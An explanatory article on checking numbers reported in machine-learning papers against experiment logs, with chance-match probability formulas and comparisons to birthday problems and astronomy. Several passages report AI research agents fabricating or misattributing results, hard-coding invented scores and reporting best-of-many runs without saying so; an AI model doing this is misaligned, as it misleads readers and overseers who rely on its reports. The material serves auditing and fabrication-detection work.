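# Coincidental matches when checking reported numbers against large experiment logs

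## What does it mean for a reported number to match an experiment log?

Machine learning papers report most of their results as numbers, such as an accuracy of 0.874 or an error of 0.045. The programs that compute these results usually write them to files, so an auditor (anyone checking whether a published number is real) can search those files for the number. Finding it there doesn't by itself confirm the result, because a large project can leave millions of numbers in its files, and a made-up result will often match one of them by coincidence.

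A *claim* is a number stated as a result in a paper, together with the words or table labels that identify what it measures. The *log* is all of a project's machine-written result files: metric records, files in data formats such as JSON and CSV, and console output. An *entry* is one number in the log, together with the key, column or line that identifies it.

### What an experiment records

A typical experiment trains a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters on example data until it performs some task well, and then measures its performance. Training depends partly on chance (the starting parameters, the order of the examples), so researchers usually repeat the experiment with several random seeds, numbers that fix the chance element, to see how much the results vary. A *run* is one execution with a fixed configuration and seed. The documentation of MLflow, a widely used program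 for tracking experiments, defines runs similarly, as executions of a piece of data science code. For each run, MLflow stores the code version, the start and end times, the input parameters and the metrics.

A *metric* is a numerical measure of a model's performance, such as accuracy (the share of correct answers) or loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). Programs can update a metric throughout a run, so one run may record many loss values where the paper reports only one. Researchers divide a dataset into a training *split*, a validation split for choosing between settings, and a test split held back for the final measurement, and the same metric takes different values on each. Many programs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at various points in training, and each checkpoint has its own scores on each split. The same files contain configuration values, such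 as the learning rate, that a person or program chose rather than measured.

The number of entries in a log grows quickly with the number of runs, metrics and recorded steps. A small project that compares three methods on two datasets with five seeds each has 30 runs. If each run saves six final metrics, the log holds 180 entries. If each run records those metrics every 100 steps over 50,000 training steps, the log holds 90,000 entries. Recording them at every step gives 9 million. The resulting paper might contain fifty numbers in all three cases.

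Commercial tracking services support even larger projects. *Logging at scale and performance*, a user guide for the Weights & Biases tracker, recommends staying within 10,000 runs per project, 500,000 steps per run, 100,000 distinct metric names per project and 100,000 recorded values per minute. An hour of logging at that rate produces 6 million values. These limits are meant to keep the service fast and do not describe a typical project, but size is already a practical obstacle for auditors. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to check 135 projects automatically. On 15 of them, the program exceeded its time limit of 20 to 40 minutes because the result files were so large.

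### Why auditors turn to the log, and why they automate the search

Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether its numbers came from a real experiment. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, illustrates this with two small tables of results for the same kind of language model. Readers are told that one table comes from a real training run and the other from a language model, and they have to pick the real one, but neither is real. Because this is a trick question, it doesn't test how well reviewers spot fakes. Still, it is hard to dispute that anyone can produce a plausible table, with sensible baselines and a modest improvement in the last row, without running anything.

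Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked projects by AI research agents, which use language models to write code, run experiments and draft the whole paper. A human author can at least answer questions about where a number came from, but the people who read an agent's paper often haven't seen its code or files.

Reported numbers are worth checking against the log because they sometimes contradict it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers to existing scientific work, and told them that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the log. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, and 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The judge was a language model, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalidated results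 in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found results that the code and stored logs did not support.

Chen and colleagues extracted 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers, or about 48 per paper. Looking up 48 numbers by hand in a log with a million entries is impractical, so a program has to do it.

### The search-anywhere check

The simplest such program works like this:

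1. Extract a number from the paper and note how many decimal places it has.
2. Go through every entry in the log, whatever run, metric or split it belongs to.
3. Round each entry to the same number of decimal places.
4. Accept the claim if any rounded entry equals it.

In symbols, write *v* for the number in the paper, *d* for its decimal places and *u* for the value of an entry. The entry agrees with the claim if

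|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10^(−*d*).

For a claim of 0.874, *d* is 3, and every entry between 0.8735 and 0.8745 counts as a match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use this rule as their baseline, but for percentages the program also tries 100 times the entry, so a claim of 8.04% can match a logged 0.0804.

Extracting reported results from a paper is error-prone. Most whole numbers in a paper are counts, indices or years, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. They evaluate only claims with at least two significant digits, because one-digit values match too many unrelated log entries. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an AI research system that checks its own numbers, gives examples of errors that a looser filter allows. The program mistook the 80 in "80GB GPU" for an experimental result and read the subscript in *S*ₖ₋₁ as a reported value of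 −1.0.

The auditor also has to decide which files belong to the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude code, notes and the paper itself, because a number in an agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. But while labelling their first sample of claims, they noticed that their program was indexing a rendered copy of the agent's paper and its leftover typesetting files as evidence, so a claim could match a copy of itself.

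A search that finds no match in the log is easier to interpret than one that finds a match, but it doesn't prove that the number was invented. An agent may have computed the value without saving it, or quoted it from earlier literature.

### Three reasons for a match

Suppose the claim is that a proposed method reaches a test accuracy of 0.874, and suppose the log contains these four entries (an invented example):

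| Run | Metric | Split | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method, seed 1 | accuracy | test | final | 0.8741 |
| Proposed method, seed 1 | accuracy | validation | 4,000 | 0.8738 |
| Baseline, seed 3 | accuracy | test | final | 0.8744 |
| Baseline, seed 2 | loss | training | 12,350 | 0.8736 |

All four values round to 0.874, so the search accepts the claim if it finds any one of them, including the training loss of a different method.

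If the number in the paper came from the top row, the search is right to accept the claim. If that row were missing and the proposed method had actually scored 0.861 on the test split, the claim would be false, but the search would still accept it because the number would match another row.

This could have happened in two ways. The author may have copied the baseline's test accuracy into the wrong cell of a table, which would make the claim a *misattributed number*, a recorded value reported as the result of a different run, metric, split or statistic. Or the author may have made the figure up, which would make it a *fabricated number*, a reported result that no experiment produced. In that case, the three remaining entries agree with it by luck. An agreement between a fabricated number and an entry that had no part in producing it is a *chance match*.

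The search-anywhere check cannot distinguish these situations because it uses only the values and ignores the first four columns of the table, which hold all the information about what each entry measures. An auditor who reads those columns can see that none of the three remaining entries is a final test accuracy of the proposed method, and can therefore use the labels to show that a claim lacks support.

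Result files are much less help in deciding between misattribution and fabrication. In the example, the paper and the log are identical in both cases. The cases differ in how the number got into the paper, which result files do not record. A transcript of the agent's session might show this, if one exists.

The same difficulty appears in real claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined by hand. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, while the log had 0.0453 as a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its proposed method. Both look like copying errors. A third claim reported a 1.57-fold overhead in CNOT gates, a basic operation in quantum circuits, but the matching 1.57 in the log was the time in seconds that one step had taken. An agent would have little apparent reason to copy a timer reading into a result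 about circuits, so coincidence seems the likelier explanation. Even a coincidental match would not show that the claim was fabricated, since the agent could have computed 1.57 and never saved it.

The human annotators in that study labeled all of these claims "wrong source", which they used whenever a value appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic. The label is sensible for someone reading files, but it describes where the number is and not how it got into the paper. A fabricated number that matched by chance would get the same label as a copying mistake.

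Comparing values can't establish that a log entry records a real measurement. Chen and colleagues describe a paper whose evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, and which reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. Any results file that such a script wrote would contain the invented figure under the right name and in the right run. The match would not be a coincidence, because the reported number did come from that entry, but an auditor would have to read the code to discover that the figure was invented.

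A matching value somewhere in the log is weak evidence for a reported number, so some AI research systems restrict where a match can come from. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps a registry of every value its runs produced, including averages, standard deviations and individual seed results. After the system drafts a paper, a separate program extracts the numbers and looks each one up only among the values for the same experimental condition, "to prevent cross-condition false positives". If a number in the abstract or results section has no match, the whole paper is rejected; elsewhere, the program replaces the number with a visible placeholder. The restriction is tighter in *ScientistOne*, where the writing program must cite a specific log line for each sentence that contains a number.

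### The claim "0.1000"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues give an example of how weak a match can be. One agent's paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a "matched raw-sensor encoder" (a component that turns sensor readings into a form the model can use). The search-anywhere check accepted this claim because 24 entries in the agent's files matched that number.

To check whether any of the 24 entries was the source of the claim, the researchers' program scored each one by how many words its key and file path shared with the text around the claim. The best-scoring entry got 0.11, just under the required 0.12. The claim presented the number as a result, but this entry was a configuration setting in a training profile, which a person or agent had chosen before training began.

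By contrast, a claim from another sentence in the same sample gave an entropy (a measure of disorder, here in a simulated quantum system) of 0.8749 bits. Only two entries matched, and the better one was 0.87487 under the key "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. Annotators judged that claim traceable.

Both numbers have four decimal places, and for each the search accepted entries from an interval 0.0001 wide, but 0.1000 had twelve times as many matches. Part of the reason is probably that people and programs often use round settings. A learning rate or threshold of 0.1 is exactly 0.1000 to four places, and a project may write out its configuration again for every run. Hardly anyone sets a parameter to 0.8749. A match with 0.1000 was therefore weaker evidence than a match with 0.8749, even before the search.

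The annotators labelled the 0.1000 claim wrong-source because the number was in the files, but not as the result that the sentence described. The label does not prove that the agent invented the number. The agent may have copied the setting by mistake, measured a real 0.1000 and failed to save it, or made up a number that happened to match 24 values in the files. The search-anywhere check would have accepted the claim in all three cases.

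## How often does a fabricated number match a log by chance?

The *chance-match rate* is the probability that a fabricated number matches at least one log entry the auditor accepts as a candidate. In the search-anywhere check, every entry is a candidate. The rate does not apply to misattributed numbers, which match because someone took them from the log.

### The simplest case

Suppose an author invents an accuracy. At a given number of decimal places, only so many different accuracies can appear in a paper, and *G* is the number of these reportable values. Suppose also that the log contains *N* entries, that each is equally likely to round to any of the *G* values, and that the entries are independent of one another. Then:

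1. A single entry agrees with the invented number with probability 1/*G*.
2. It disagrees with probability 1 − 1/*G*.
3. All *N* entries disagree with probability (1 − 1/*G*)^*N*.
4. At least one entry agrees with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*G*)^*N*.

When *G* is large, 1 − 1/*G* is very close to e^(−1/*G*), so

chance-match rate ≈ 1 − e^(−*N*/*G*).

The ratio *N*/*G* is the expected number of matches, meaning the average number of entries that agree with the invented number. When the ratio is small, the rate is almost equal to it, so an expected 0.02 matches gives a rate of about 2%. With one expected match the rate is 63%, and with three it is 95%. The rate reaches 50% when *N* is about 0.69 times *G*.

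A lecture text from Gresham College (2024) applies the same reasoning to bank cards. The lecturer's PIN was the same as the access code of a café in York, a city of 141,671 people. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes, so if each resident has one card with a random PIN, about 14 cards should share the café's code. The match would surprise any of those cardholders, but the chance that no card in York matches is less than one in a million.

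### Accuracies between 60 and 100 percent

If the results in a field usually fall between 60% and 100%, that range contains about 400 reportable values with one decimal place, 4,000 with two, and 40,000 with three. The table shows the chance-match rate for logs of different sizes, counting only entries within the range.

| Accuracies in the log | One decimal | Two decimals | Three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
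| 100 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 92% | 22% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% |

An invented 87.4% will probably match something once the log holds about 280 accuracies. An invented 87.43% needs about 2,800.

The same percentages repeat along the diagonals because each extra decimal place makes *G* ten times larger, which offsets a log ten times larger. A two-decimal claim checked against 10,000 accuracies is therefore as likely to match by chance as a one-decimal claim checked against 1,000.

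The extra digit reduces chance matches only if the logged values vary in that digit. Accuracy on a test set of 1,000 examples is always a multiple of 0.1%, so reporting 87.40% instead of 87.4% doesn't exclude any matching log entries. An invented 87.43% can't match any entry for that test set, because no single run could produce that score. The GRIM test, a method from psychology that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, uses the same kind of arithmetic to find reported averages that are impossible for the sample size.

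At the other extreme, the auditor might compare a claim with only one entry. With *N* = 1, an invented two-decimal accuracy in this example would match about once in 4,000 attempts. The benchmark paper *Into the Unknown* reproduces part of a run in which an agent wrote a script to check 19 numbers in its own paper, each against a specific value in a specific result file.

### Why this is not the birthday problem

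In the birthday problem, a room needs only 23 people before two of them probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any of those pairs could match. A log search is more like looking for someone who shares *your* birthday. You would need 253 other people in the room to probably find a match, since each of them provides only one comparison.

*A Double Birthday Paradox in the Study of Coincidences* (2024) gives an example from six Canadian lotteries in which players choose six numbers from 49. Over 20 years the lotteries held 12,504 draws, and 13 times a draw repeated an earlier set of winning numbers. Someone who had bought one ticket for every draw would have had a probability of only 0.00089 of winning the top prize. A fabricated number is like the ticket because it is compared once with each log entry, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the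 log. Repeats among the draws are much more common because there are about 78 million pairs of draws.

The distinction also matters in forensic genetics. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (2007) discusses matching profiles that researchers found in an Arizona database of 65,000 people. The database contains over two billion pairs of profiles, which makes the finding less surprising. Searching it for one suspect's profile would involve only 65,000 comparisons.

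For logs, the difference is large. DasGupta (2005), in *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*, gives a rule for the number of people needed for an even chance that two have birthdays within *k* days of each other:

*n* ≈ 1.2 × √(*m* / (2*k* + 1)),

where *m* is the number of days in the year. With 4,000 reportable accuracies in place of days and exact matches only (*k* = 0), the rule gives about 76. So in a log of 76 evenly spread accuracies, two of them will probably agree to two decimals. A fabricated accuracy would match one of those 76 entries only 1.9% of the time.

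An auditor who uses the birthday formula will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a match for a particular claim. A related mistake is to ask whether *any* number in a paper matches. If a paper contained 50 fabricated two-decimal accuracies and the log held 100 real ones, the chance of at least one match would be 71%, but on average only 1.2 of the 50 would match.

The general literature on coincidences still applies to logs. In *Methods for Studying Coincidences*, Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) extend the birthday problem to near matches, unequal probabilities and dependent events. They also identify common reasons why coincidences happen more often than people expect. One is that people count near matches as matches, as a search does when it rounds log entries. Another, which they call the law of truly large numbers, is that very unlikely events become likely when there are enough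 opportunities.

### A formula for uneven logs

Real entries don't spread evenly between 60% and 100%, so the auditor needs to know how many entries lie near the claimed value. The *match window* is the interval of logged values that a checking rule accepts as agreeing with a claim. Under ordinary rounding, the window for 87.4 runs from 87.35 to 87.45 and has a width of 0.1. Write *w* for this width, *v* for the claimed value and *f*(*v*) for the density of entries there, which is the share of all entries per unit of the scale. Then

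expected matches = *N* × *w* × *f*(*v*),

and the chance-match rate for that value is approximately 1 − e^(−expected matches). For entries that spread evenly over 40 percentage points, the density is 1/40 per point. With 1,000 entries and one decimal place, that gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 1/40 = 2.5 expected matches, the same as *N*/*G*.

An auditor can estimate the density of logged values near a claim by counting entries in a somewhat wider interval around it. If the log has 200 accuracies between 87 and 88, an invented 87.4 should match about 20 of them. An invented 87.43 should match about two, which gives it an 86% chance of matching at least one.

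If the matching rule accepts more than one scale, the expected number of chance matches is the sum of the expected numbers at each scale. For example, if a claim of 87.4% can match either 87.4 or 0.874, the auditor must count entries near both values. In a log that mostly stores fractions, nearly all the chance matches may come from entries near 0.874. Doubling the width of the matching window doubles the expected number of matches.

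Astronomers use this formula in two dimensions. When a star explodes, they often want to know which galaxy it belongs to, and an unrelated galaxy may appear close to it in the sky by chance. *SPLASH* (2025), which presents a program for classifying these explosions, uses

*P* = 1 − exp[−π(δ*R*)² *n*],

where δ*R* is an effective distance between the explosion and the galaxy's center, and *n* is the number of equally bright or brighter galaxies per unit area. Here the window is a circle, and its area replaces the width *w*. *SPLASH* accepts a galaxy only if *P* is below 0.1. In the 60-to-100 example, a two-decimal accuracy would meet that standard only if the log held about 420 accuracies or fewer.

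The formula worked well on real data in at least one case. *ROSAT All-Sky Survey observations of IRAS galaxies* searched for X-ray sources near 14,315 galaxies and predicted 98 coincidental pairs within a set distance. To test the prediction, the researchers shifted the X-ray positions by half a degree, so that any remaining pairs would be coincidental. In five such tests, they counted between 101 and 113 pairs, at most about 15% more than predicted.

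That calculation assumed that both sets of objects were evenly spread over the sky. *Host Galaxy Properties and Offset Distributions of Fast Radio Bursts* (2020), which uses the same formula for brief bursts of radio waves, notes that its galaxy density ignores clustering. Ignoring clustering is likely to cause larger errors in experiment logs, where many runs may attempt the same task and reach similar scores.

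### Where results and fabricated numbers fall

Suppose a log contains 1,000 final accuracies that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 87% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About two-thirds of them then lie between 85% and 89%. For an invented number with two decimal places, the formula gives:

| Invented accuracy | Expected matches | Chance-match rate |
|---|---|---|
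| 87.00% | 1.99 | 86% |
| 89.00% | 1.21 | 70% |
| 91.00% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 93.00% | 0.02 | 2% |

If the same 1,000 entries were spread evenly between 60% and 100%, an invented number anywhere in that range would have a 22% chance of matching one. That estimate would be far too low for an invented 87% and too high for an invented 93%.

The overall rate therefore also depends on which numbers people or agents invent. Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that a fabricated number has the value *v*. The average chance-match rate is

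Σ *q*(*v*) × [1 − e^(−*N* *w* *f*(*v*))],

where the sum runs over all reportable values. In words, the auditor calculates the rate at each value and gives more weight to the values that a fabricator is more likely to choose.

For the bell-shaped log above, the average chance of a coincidental match is 14% if fabricated numbers are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, because many of them fall where the log has almost no entries. The average rises to 71% if fabricated numbers follow the same bell curve as the real results. An author who wants to claim an improvement might invent numbers around 91%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives an average of about 27%.

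Fabricated numbers are unlikely to be spread evenly, because an author who wants readers to believe a result will choose a plausible value. For ordinary results, plausible values tend to be close to what real runs achieve, and the log has the most entries there. The even-spread formula will therefore often give too low a rate for ordinary results, though it can give too high a rate for claims of exceptional performance. An auditor rarely knows *q*(*v*), so it makes sense to calculate the average under several assumptions about it.

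In the birthday problem, a shared birthday is more likely when some birthdays are more common than others. DasGupta describes a model in which the frequencies of the days are random and vary widely, and a group then needs only 17 people for an even chance of a shared birthday. In a log search, uneven data can raise or lower the rate of chance matches, depending on whether the fabricated number falls where the entries cluster.

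### Repeated values and copies

Some values occur far more often than their neighbors. Counters start at zero, a perfect score is exactly 1, and round settings such as 0.1000 recur. A smooth density can't describe these spikes. The claim 0.1000 would have matched even if nearby values had been rare in that agent's files.

Extra decimal places don't make this kind of match less likely. A setting of exactly 0.1 matches a claim of 0.1, 0.10 or 0.1000000, so the rule that one more digit offsets a tenfold larger log fails for round numbers. If a project logs its settings, an auditor should assume that any claim equal to a common setting will match.

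Copies of the same result make the calculation overstate the chance of a match. Programs often save a result in several places, such as a JSON file, a summary table and the console output. Suppose a log with 1,000 accuracies contains 250 results, each saved four times. In the 60-to-100 example at two decimals, counting all 1,000 entries gives a chance-match rate of 22%, but the correct rate is 6%. The expected number of matching entries is the same in both calculations, but a fabricated number that matches one copy matches all four, so fewer fabricated numbers have any match.

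Duplicates occur in real logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 18 claims that annotators could trace but for which the checker had ranked another entry above the correct one. The causes they list include near-duplicates, console lines, and entries with uninformative names.

Related results that aren't exact copies can also reduce the number of different values. After a model stops improving, its accuracy may stay almost the same for thousands of recorded steps. Runs with different seeds may finish within a few tenths of a point of each other. These entries aren't independent, so each new one adds less to the chance of a match than the formula assumes.

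A simple way to handle copies and related results is to count distinct values after rounding. Let *D* be the number of different reportable values that occur in the log. If a fabricated number is equally likely to be any of the *G* reportable values, its chance-match rate is exactly *D*/*G*, even if the log entries are dependent or unevenly spread. If fabricated numbers favor some values, the rate is the sum of *q*(*v*), the probability of fabricating *v*, over the values that occur in the log.

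The auditor can also convert *D* into an effective number of entries, which is the number of independent, evenly spread entries that would give the same rate:

effective *N* = −*G* × ln(1 − *D*/*G*).

If 1,000 accuracies cover only 240 of the 4,000 two-decimal values, *D*/*G* is 6% and the effective *N* is about 250.

### Training curves

A model's accuracy usually starts low and rises during training. If the program records the accuracy at every step, the log may contain nearly every value between the starting accuracy and the best one. If the accuracy never rises by more than the width of the match window in one step, it can't skip a window, so every reportable value in that range will match.

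An idealized accuracy curve starts at 60% and approaches 92%, closing one ten-thousandth of the remaining gap at each step. The first step adds 0.0032 percentage points, already less than the 0.01-point window for a two-decimal claim. Each window contains four or five log entries near 70% and about 50 near 90%, where the curve rises more slowly. After 50,000 steps the curve has reached 91.78%, so any invented two-decimal accuracy between 60% and 91.78% will match an entry.

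If the program saves the accuracy only every 100 steps, the same curve produces 500 entries, with gaps between the recorded values. An invented number near 70% has about a 5% chance of matching, and one near 90% has about a 50% chance. Near 91.5%, the recorded values are so close together that a match is still certain. With 30 runs whose curves differ slightly, the chance near 70% rises to about 75%, because the gaps fall in different places in each run.

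Real curves also fluctuate above and below the general trend. The extra values tend to fill gaps, especially late in training, when the average accuracy changes slowly.

Accuracies measured on small batches (the groups of examples that a model processes together during training) are an important exception. With 64 examples in a batch, accuracy can take only 26 different values between 60% and 100%. Even a million recorded steps would cover only those 26 of the 4,000 two-decimal values in that range, or 0.65%. An invented 87.50% would match because it is 56 correct out of 64, but an invented 87.43% would not. Running averages of these accuracies, and training losses, can take many more values.

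Most bulky files in a log contain curves or other raw data, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried ignoring them. Their rule excludes, for example, CSV files with more than 200 rows and JSON lists with more than 20 numbers. The share of deliberately wrong values that matched a number in the log fell from 87% to 72%. The remaining files were still large enough to match most wrong values, so training curves could explain only part of the problem in those projects.

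A fabricated accuracy that is higher than every recorded value can't match directly. In the idealized run, an invented 92.50% is above the final 91.78%, and recording the curve more often wouldn't change that. A log search may therefore catch a record-breaking score invented for a new method. It will probably miss a low score invented to make a competing method look worse, because that number is likely to fall on part of a training curve and match.

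The upper limit depends on which entries the auditor accepts. In the search-anywhere check, a test accuracy of 92.50% could match a training accuracy, which is often higher, or an unrelated fraction of 0.925. It could also match a value computed from several entries, if the rule allows this. For errors and losses, where lower is better, an impressive fabricated result may instead lie below every recorded value.

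### How large real logs are

Take again the example of a small project with 30 runs. If one of the recorded metrics is accuracy and the values spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the chance-match rates depend on the recording frequency as follows:

| Accuracy saved | Entries | One decimal | Two decimals | Three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of each run | 30 | 7% | 0.75% | 0.075% |
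| Every 100 steps for 50,000 steps | 15,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | 31% |
| At every step | 1.5 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The experiments are the same in all three cases. Detailed records usually help auditors establish what happened in each run, but they make an unrestricted search for a number much less informative.

Experiment tracker documentation gives some idea of how many values a run can contain. W&B recommends recording fewer than 10,000 points per metric to keep charts responsive, and warns that pages load more slowly when a line has over a million. In the 60-to-100 example, a single accuracy metric with 10,000 evenly spread points has a 92% chance of matching an invented two-decimal number.

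Databricks, which hosts the MLflow tracker for its customers, lists a limit of one million metric steps per run and 500,000 runs per experiment. A metric step is roughly one recorded value of one metric. Microsoft's *Experiment tracking and observability*, a guide to using MLflow when training models, gives a limit of 10 million metric steps and warns that recording every batch of a large training run can reach it. Neither limit is a typical log size, but users can store millions of values from one run.

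Auditors need the full exported data to use any of these formulas. When a line has more than 1,000 points, W&B sends only a sample of 1,000 to the user's browser. The sample may change when the page reloads, so a number that appears on the chart once could be missing the next time. Counting the points on the chart would also give an *N* of 1,000 for a metric that might have a million entries.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues excluded 16 published agent projects that exceeded their 10 GB storage limit and another 15 on which their program ran out of time. The excluded projects were the largest in the benchmark. They may not contain the most recorded values, since projects can also store models, images and datasets, but if they do, a fabricated number would be even more likely to match a value by chance there than in the projects they could check.

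## What happens when differences, ratios and averages also count?

The calculations so far compare a claim with one entry at a time, but many numbers in a paper, such as differences, ratios and averages over seeds, are computed from several entries. Such a *derived value* can be correct even if no file contains it.

Suppose three runs of a proposed method reach test accuracies of 87.1%, 87.6% and 87.5%, and three runs of a baseline reach 85.0%, 85.9% and 85.3% (an invented example). A paper could correctly report:

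- average accuracies of 87.4% and 85.4%
- an improvement of 2.0 percentage points
- a relative improvement of 2.3%, because 2.0 is 2.3% of 85.4
- a 13.7% reduction in errors, because the error rate fell from 14.6% to 12.6%

None of these five numbers is among the six entries, so an auditor who accepts only direct matches would find no support for any of them.

Papers by AI agents contain numbers like these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified 53 unsupported claims by hand. Six had no supporting entry anywhere, and some of those appear to be values the agent calculated while writing and never saved. Some audits therefore check calculated values too. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes one that compares a generated report's relative improvements and token reductions (decreases in the amount of text a model processes) with the source data.

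In an unrestricted search, counting differences, ratios and averages would change few verdicts. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built does no arithmetic beyond converting percentages, yet on average only 0.8% to 6.6% of claims, depending on the agent, matched nothing in the result files. More arithmetic could help only with those claims, and it would give fabricated numbers many more ways to match.

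### How many values can a log produce?

Each pair of entries gives one difference, ignoring sign, and two ratios, because 87.4/85.4 and 85.4/87.4 are different numbers. It also gives two relative changes, since a relative change is a ratio minus one. The number of possible averages grows faster as the log gets longer, because an average can combine more than two entries.

| Calculation | Number from *n* entries | *n* = 50 | *n* = 1,000 |
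|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct match) | *n* | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unsigned difference | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 1,225 | 499,500 |
| Ratio or relative change | *n*(*n* − 1) | 2,450 | 999,000 |
| Average of three | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 | 19,600 | 166 million |

Papers also combine these calculations, often reporting an improvement as the difference between two averages, each over three seeds. Fifty entries allow about 159 million such differences, even if no entry appears in both averages.

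Reporting the best of several results doesn't add any values that a reported number could match, because the best result is itself a log entry. However, every entry is the best of some group of runs, so a rule that accepts "best of several" without fixing the group accepts any entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and a log search would find every number they submitted.

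### A fabricated improvement of 2.0 points

Suppose a log contains 50 accuracies, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 100%. The formula for direct matches gives an invented accuracy with one decimal place 50 × 0.1/40 = 0.125 expected matches, or about a 12% chance of at least one match.

For an invented improvement, the auditor needs the density of the differences. Two accuracies can differ by 2 points if the lower one is anywhere between 60% and 98%. They can differ by 30 points only if the lower one is between 60% and 70%. Small differences are therefore more common than large ones. The density for a difference of *d* points is

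*f*(*d*) = 2(40 − *d*)/40².

On a graph this is a triangle, highest at zero and falling in a straight line to nothing at 40 points. At 2 points the density is 0.0475 per point. A claim of "2.0 points" accepts any difference from 1.95 to 2.05, so

expected matches = 1,225 × 0.1 × 0.0475 ≈ 5.8,

and the chance-match rate is 99.7%. Even absurdly large improvements will often match:

| Invented improvement | Expected matches | Chance-match rate |
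|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 5.8 | 99.7% |
| 10.0 points | 4.6 | 99% |
| 20.0 points | 3.1 | 95% |
| 30.0 points | 1.5 | 78% |
| 38.0 points | 0.3 | 26% |

Even when results are reported to two decimal places, an invented improvement of 2.00 points has a 44% chance of matching, while an invented accuracy has a 1.2% chance of matching one of the 50 entries.

Searching for a difference is like the birthday problem, because any pair of entries can produce the match. With 18 accuracies in the log, an invented 2.0-point improvement has an even chance of matching the difference between some pair. An invented accuracy has the same chance of matching an entry only when the log contains about 280. Doubling the size of the log roughly quadruples the expected number of matching differences.

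Real accuracies tend to cluster, which makes small differences even more common. If the 50 accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an invented 2.0-point improvement can be expected to match about 27 differences by chance, instead of 5.8.

Allowing averages of any three entries produces even more coincidental matches. With the 50 evenly spread accuracies, an invented average of 80.0% would match about 110 of the 19,600 possible averages. Fewer averages fall near the ends of the range, but an invented 95.0% would still match about ten.

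### How far to trust these estimates

Converting expected matches to a chance-match rate relies on the Poisson approximation, which treats the candidates as independent. Differences aren't independent, because all 1,225 come from the same 50 numbers, each of which is used in 49 of them. This dependence has little effect when the accuracies are scattered at random. The variance of the number of matches for a 2.0-point improvement is then about 5.9, close to the Poisson value of 5.8.

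Regular patterns in the data cause larger errors. If the 50 accuracies were equally spaced, neighboring values would be about 0.82 points apart. An invented 1.6-point improvement would then match 48 pairs, while an invented 2.0-point improvement would match none. Small test sets produce similar patterns. With 40 test examples, all accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, so no two single runs can differ by 2.0 points.

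As with direct matches, the auditor can avoid the approximation by counting distinct reportable values. In the random example, the differences cover about 84% of the one-decimal values between 0 and 40 points on average.

### Spurious programs

Researchers who work on answering questions about tables studied this problem before AI agents were writing papers. Their systems translate a question into a short program that computes the answer. The training data often contain only questions and answers, so the system has to search for programs that produce the right answer. Some of those programs, called *spurious programs*, perform the wrong calculation and get the right answer by accident.

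*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) gives an example from an Olympic medal table. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals, and the answer is five. A program can get five by counting those nations or by looking up Japan's rank, which also happens to be five. To remove programs that are right only by coincidence, the researchers ran all the candidates on other tables and discarded those whose results differed too much from the majority's. This can fail if most of the candidates are wrong in the same way.

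Accidental success is especially common when there are only two possible answers. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) worked with true-or-false statements about simple images, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". A random program has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about one image. Each statement in their dataset came with four images, so they required the same program to be right on all four, which cut the chance to 1 in 16. A search through 15,000 random programs would still find about 940 that passed by luck. Training with this requirement alone failed on their dataset, and they had to add hand-written sentence patterns with matching programs.

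Numerical answers are harder to reach by accident, but a large search still finds wrong programs that produce them. In *HiTab*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) collected questions about statistical tables and tried 15,000 random programs for each one. On average, 6.12 programs per question gave the right answer, or about 0.04% of those tried. Human annotators had already recorded which table headings, cells and operations belonged to each question. When the researchers also required a program to satisfy at least two constraints based on these records, the average fell to 2.13.

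The constraints also improved the trained systems. The researchers checked 150 sampled questions by hand and found that the rate of spurious programs, which reach the right answer through a wrong calculation, fell from 22.7% to 10.3% for one training method and from 39.3% to 23.9% for another.

Cheng and colleagues found that most spurious programs followed two patterns, and both have counterparts in experiment logs. Sometimes several cells contained the same value, and the program selected the wrong one. Other programs took the maximum of the wrong group of cells, but the same cell was also the largest in the correct group. A claim about the best of several runs has the same weakness, since a matching maximum doesn't show which runs the author compared.

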